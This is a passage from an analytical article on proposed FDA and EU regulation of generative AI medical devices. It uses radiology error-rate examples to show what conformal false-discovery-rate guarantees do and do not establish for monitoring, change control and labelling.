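The FDR target is an absolute number, but the FDA is considering relative standards. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two possible comparators, the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and a median clinician. Depending on the intended use, the comparison might involve the device alone or a clinician and device together.

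A relative standard is sensible, because a 5% error rate could be better or worse than current practice. But selection makes the comparison easy to get wrong. Suppose a hospital's radiologists make errors in 6% of all reports, with a rate of 2% on the clearest 60% of X-rays and 12% on the rest. The selection procedure releases the software's drafts for the clearest 60%, and 5% of those drafts contain errors. That is lower than the radiologists' overall rate of 6% but higher than their 2% on the same X-rays. Switching to the software for those X-rays would raise the hospital's overall error rate from 6% to 7.8%.

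A fair test therefore has to compare clinicians and software on the cases the procedure releases. It should also check the cases the procedure holds back, because a radiologist who sees only difficult X-rays may perform differently on them.

### Monitoring, and what it could replace

In its discussion paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This may be the paper's most consequential question. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's apparent willingness to make this trade as a notable theme. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmark tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. The FDA also asks who should do this work, and whether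 other AI systems could do some of it.

For example, if radiologists check 300 released reports before launch and find nine errors, the estimated error rate is 3%, with an upper limit of about 5.2% at 95% confidence. If they check 3,000 reports and find 90 errors, the estimate is still 3%, but the upper limit falls to about 3.6%. Under the proposed exchange, the device could go on sale after the first 300 checks. If its true error rate turned out to be 5%, patients treated in the meantime would have been exposed to more errors than the 3% estimate implied.

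Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review and so has a commercial interest, argues strongly for the exchange. It says a study before launch measures one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz is more doubtful that the exchange will happen. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed data collected after launch to settle some open questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to use that option. The FDA is piloting a related program, TEMPO, which according to MedTech Dive lets companies collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorization requirements.

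An average guarantee could make the exchange look safer than it is. A manufacturer might present a theorem as a reason to need less evidence before launch, even though the theorem's main assumption is that future cases resemble the calibration cases, which is what monitoring is meant to check. Conformal selection commits the manufacturer to a number that clinicians can compare with their findings when they review real outputs, but it doesn't replace those clinicians.

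### When the model changes

Generative devices can change because the manufacturer updates them or because another company updates the model they run on. The FDA is considering responses that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA approval before the change takes effect. A *predetermined change control plan* is an option between these two. It lets a manufacturer describe certain changes in advance and then make them without a new application. Hall Render notes that this fits generative AI awkwardly, since manufacturers can't fully specify changes they don't yet know about.

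Conformal methods could ease that problem, because the manufacturer can specify the test next year's model will have to pass even though it can't yet describe the model. The plan could fix the error criterion, the target level, the minimum number of calibration cases and the rule for computing the threshold. After each update, the manufacturer would recalibrate as the plan prescribes.

Two versions of a model can meet the same FDR target and still differ in clinically important ways. The old version might miss rib fractures in 5% of its released reports, while the new one misses collapsed lungs in 5%. The new version might also release far fewer reports about infants. A change plan would therefore need limits on the overall FDR, on particular kinds of error, and on the release rate in each patient group.

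Model updates by another company are harder to handle because the manufacturer may not know about them. The FDA asks whether model developers would voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including subgroup performance and commitments to give notice of updates. A manufacturer can calibrate a model without knowing its design, but it has to know when the model changes.

### What doctors and industry replied

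The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA had received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes their advice as widely varied. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all commented.

Provider groups want technology companies to be held accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices because, they argue, the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Medical Association has also called for risk-based oversight.

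The providers' position is hard to put into practice for an average guarantee. The developer chooses the method and writes the software, but whether the guarantee holds at a particular hospital depends on that hospital's scanners, patients and habits, and only the hospital has the recent cases needed to check it. To take responsibility, the developer needs regular access to local cases with reliable labels, and somebody has to pay radiologists to label them. If the hospital never checks and the developer never sees the data, the guarantee may fail without either noticing.

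The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents manufacturers and model developers among others, supports the two axes in principle but objects to how the FDA might use them. It wants clear criteria with worked examples, and fears that sharp lines on the grid would encourage companies to design products around the boundaries instead of the real risk. It also opposes treating software for patients as automatically riskier. A tool that prepares questions for a later appointment is different from one that tells the patient to change a dose today.

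The Chamber wants manufacturers to show how well a device performs specific tasks, where it is and isn't reliable, and what uncertainty remains, rather than claim general competence. A single average error rate doesn't meet that standard either, which is notable because the standard comes from industry. A company that followed the Chamber's advice would publish separate results for different tasks and kinds of patients.

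Other groups had raised similar concerns before the discussion paper appeared. In 2025, the technology trade association CTA warned against restrictive requirements and against forcing generative AI into rules written for unchanging physical products. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association argued that the FDA's monitoring of devices in use still had gaps and should reflect risk.

Lenz's more basic objection to the discussion paper is that the FDA doesn't explain how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary, even though a manufacturer is supposed to derive its pass mark from those requirements. Setting an FDR target has the same problem. The theorem works equally well for 1%, 5% or 20%, so the number has to come from a judgment about what errors are tolerable in that use.

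### Europe and the international standards

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, classifies software that informs diagnosis or treatment by how severe the harm from the resulting decisions could be. Such software is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The class affects how closely an outside body examines the product.

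The regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. Suppose a manufacturer certifies its reports at a 5% false discovery rate, but could reach 2% by having radiologists read a few more drafts each day. Proof that the rate is below the 5% target wouldn't show that the manufacturer had reduced the risk as far as the regulation requires.

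The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, which includes most medical devices that need an outside assessment. Manufacturers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, keep it consistent throughout the product's life and declare it in the instructions for use. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. An FDR target chosen in advance seems to qualify. But the Act doesn't specify a metric or number, and also requires risk management, human oversight and, where appropriate, information about performance for specific groups.

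These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. The Act as adopted applies them from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this date to 2 August 2028 at the latest. A month later, it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. The Medical Device Regulation's duties apply regardless.

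Manufacturers in Europe and the United States commonly organize their risk management around ISO 14971, an international standard that defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Lenz compares the FDA's two axes to this definition, reasoning that harm from a wrong output becomes more likely as software acts more independently.

An error rate is only the first step towards a probability of harm. Suppose 5% of released reports are wrong, 2% of the wrong ones miss a collapsed lung, and one in ten of those misses causes serious harm before another doctor notices. The probability of serious harm from this cause is

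$$0.05\times 0.02\times 0.1=0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000 released reports. A hospital that releases 300 reports a day would expect about 11 such cases a year. If 20% of the errors were missed collapsed lungs, it would expect about 110, at exactly the same error rate. The guarantee limits only the first factor, and even there the calculation needs the marginal FDR, which can be higher than the certified FDR. The other two factors have to come from a study of the errors and of what doctors do with the reports.

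International principles for *good machine learning practice* are similar. The FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten in 2021, and an international forum of device regulators issued its own version in January 2025. The regulators call for data that represent the intended patients, test data that are independent of the training data, clear information for users and monitoring after launch. They also ask manufacturers to consider how well people and the AI perform together. Conformal guarantees cover only the AI's output. If doctors stop looking at X-rays carefully because the reports are certified, care gets worse without any change in the FDR.

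### How much evidence do authorized devices have?

Compared with these aims, the evidence behind existing products is thin. A survey of 1,357 FDA-authorized AI devices linked only 34 (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients. Some devices may have had trials that were unregistered or couldn't be matched to a product, but these are unlikely to change the overall conclusion.

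According to Medical Device Network, many AI devices on the US market rely mainly on tests with past data or fixed benchmarks, and the FDA has noted that such tests are not designed to predict behaviour in changing, real-world conditions.

An FDR certificate doesn't show that patients do better, which is the evidence most of the devices lack. A correct report may arrive too late to change treatment, or may describe something that needed no treatment. A device with a valid certificate and no other evidence would still belong with the 1,354 that the survey didn't find tested on patient outcomes. A supporter of conformal methods could use these figures to ask for equal treatment, and the point about consistency is fair. If hundreds of devices reached the market on retrospective accuracy figures, it seems unfair to demand a trial from a company that offers an accuracy figure and a theorem.

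### The demands one by one

The table compares what regulators ask about with what a guarantee provides. Some demands are legal duties, while others appear only in recommendations or in the FDA's discussion paper.

| Demand | What an FDR or coverage guarantee supplies | What the manufacturer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Intended population | An average error limit for the population that the calibration cases represent | Evidence that this population matches the intended patients, clinics and equipment |
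| Subgroups | Nothing in the ordinary version; separate limits if the manufacturer calibrates each group | A justified list of groups, and enough labelled cases in each |
| Severity | Nothing if all errors count equally; a limit on average harm if the method weights them | A judgment of how bad each error is, and separate limits for the worst ones |
| Change control | A rule for recomputing the threshold after an update | Notice of every update, fresh cases, and a check that errors haven't become more serious |
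| Monitoring | A target to compare new results with, but no reliable warning when the guarantee fails | Regular expert review of released outputs, and a plan for what to do if errors increase |
| Information for users | An average error rate or coverage level | A plain description of what counts as an error and of whom the average covers |

Methods exist for the second and third rows, but they need more data and more decisions. A manufacturer that quotes only "FDR at most 5%" has probably not used any of them.

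### Evidence of what?

The strongest argument for letting regulators consider these guarantees is that the usual alternative, a sensitivity study, relies on much the same assumption. A study in Boston is informative about Nairobi only if the patients and scanners are similar enough. Regulators don't reject diagnostic studies for this reason, so it would be odd to reject conformal guarantees for it. Conformal guarantees also have an advantage for generative AI, since they work even when the manufacturer can't inspect the model underlying its product.

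A more serious objection is that the manufacturer controls almost every input to the FDR figure: the calibration cases, the target and the definition of an acceptable output. If the X-ray criterion allowed three mismatched findings instead of two, the procedure could release more reports at the same 5% target. For benchmarks, the FDA's discussion paper suggests that whoever judges the outputs, whether a person or an AI system, be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. A regulator would need at least the same independence for an FDR claim.

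At the FDA's 2024 advisory meeting, agency scientist Badano described expert evaluation as adaptable and clinically relevant but costly and subjective, according to the FDA summary. If two radiologists disagree about whether a report is acceptable, the error rate depends on which one the manufacturer asked. The application should therefore state how often the judges disagreed.

A regulator can also ask what the theorem adds to a direct test. Suppose independent radiologists check 600 released reports from hospitals that contributed nothing to calibration and find 20 errors. The error rate is 3.3%, with an upper limit of about 4.8% at 95% confidence if the errors are independent. This supports a claim that the error rate at those hospitals is below 5%, without any theorem. If the errors cluster by hospital, the upper limit is higher and may exceed 5%.

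Conformal selection adds a rule for choosing the cutoff, and for choosing it again when the model or the patients change. In ISO 14971's terms, this rule is a *risk control*, a measure that a manufacturer builds in to reduce risk and then must verify. A regulator could reasonably accept the theorem as a reason to expect the rule to work, and the test on 600 reports as evidence that it did work. Neither is evidence that the device is safe for infants, that it rarely misses a collapsed lung, or that patients benefit from it.

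The label should make the same distinction. A doctor can learn very little from "FDR at most 5%". A more useful label would state that independent radiologists checked 600 released reports on adults at named hospitals, found errors in 20 and judged three of the errors serious. It would also give the date of the last check and state that the manufacturer hasn't tested the device on children.
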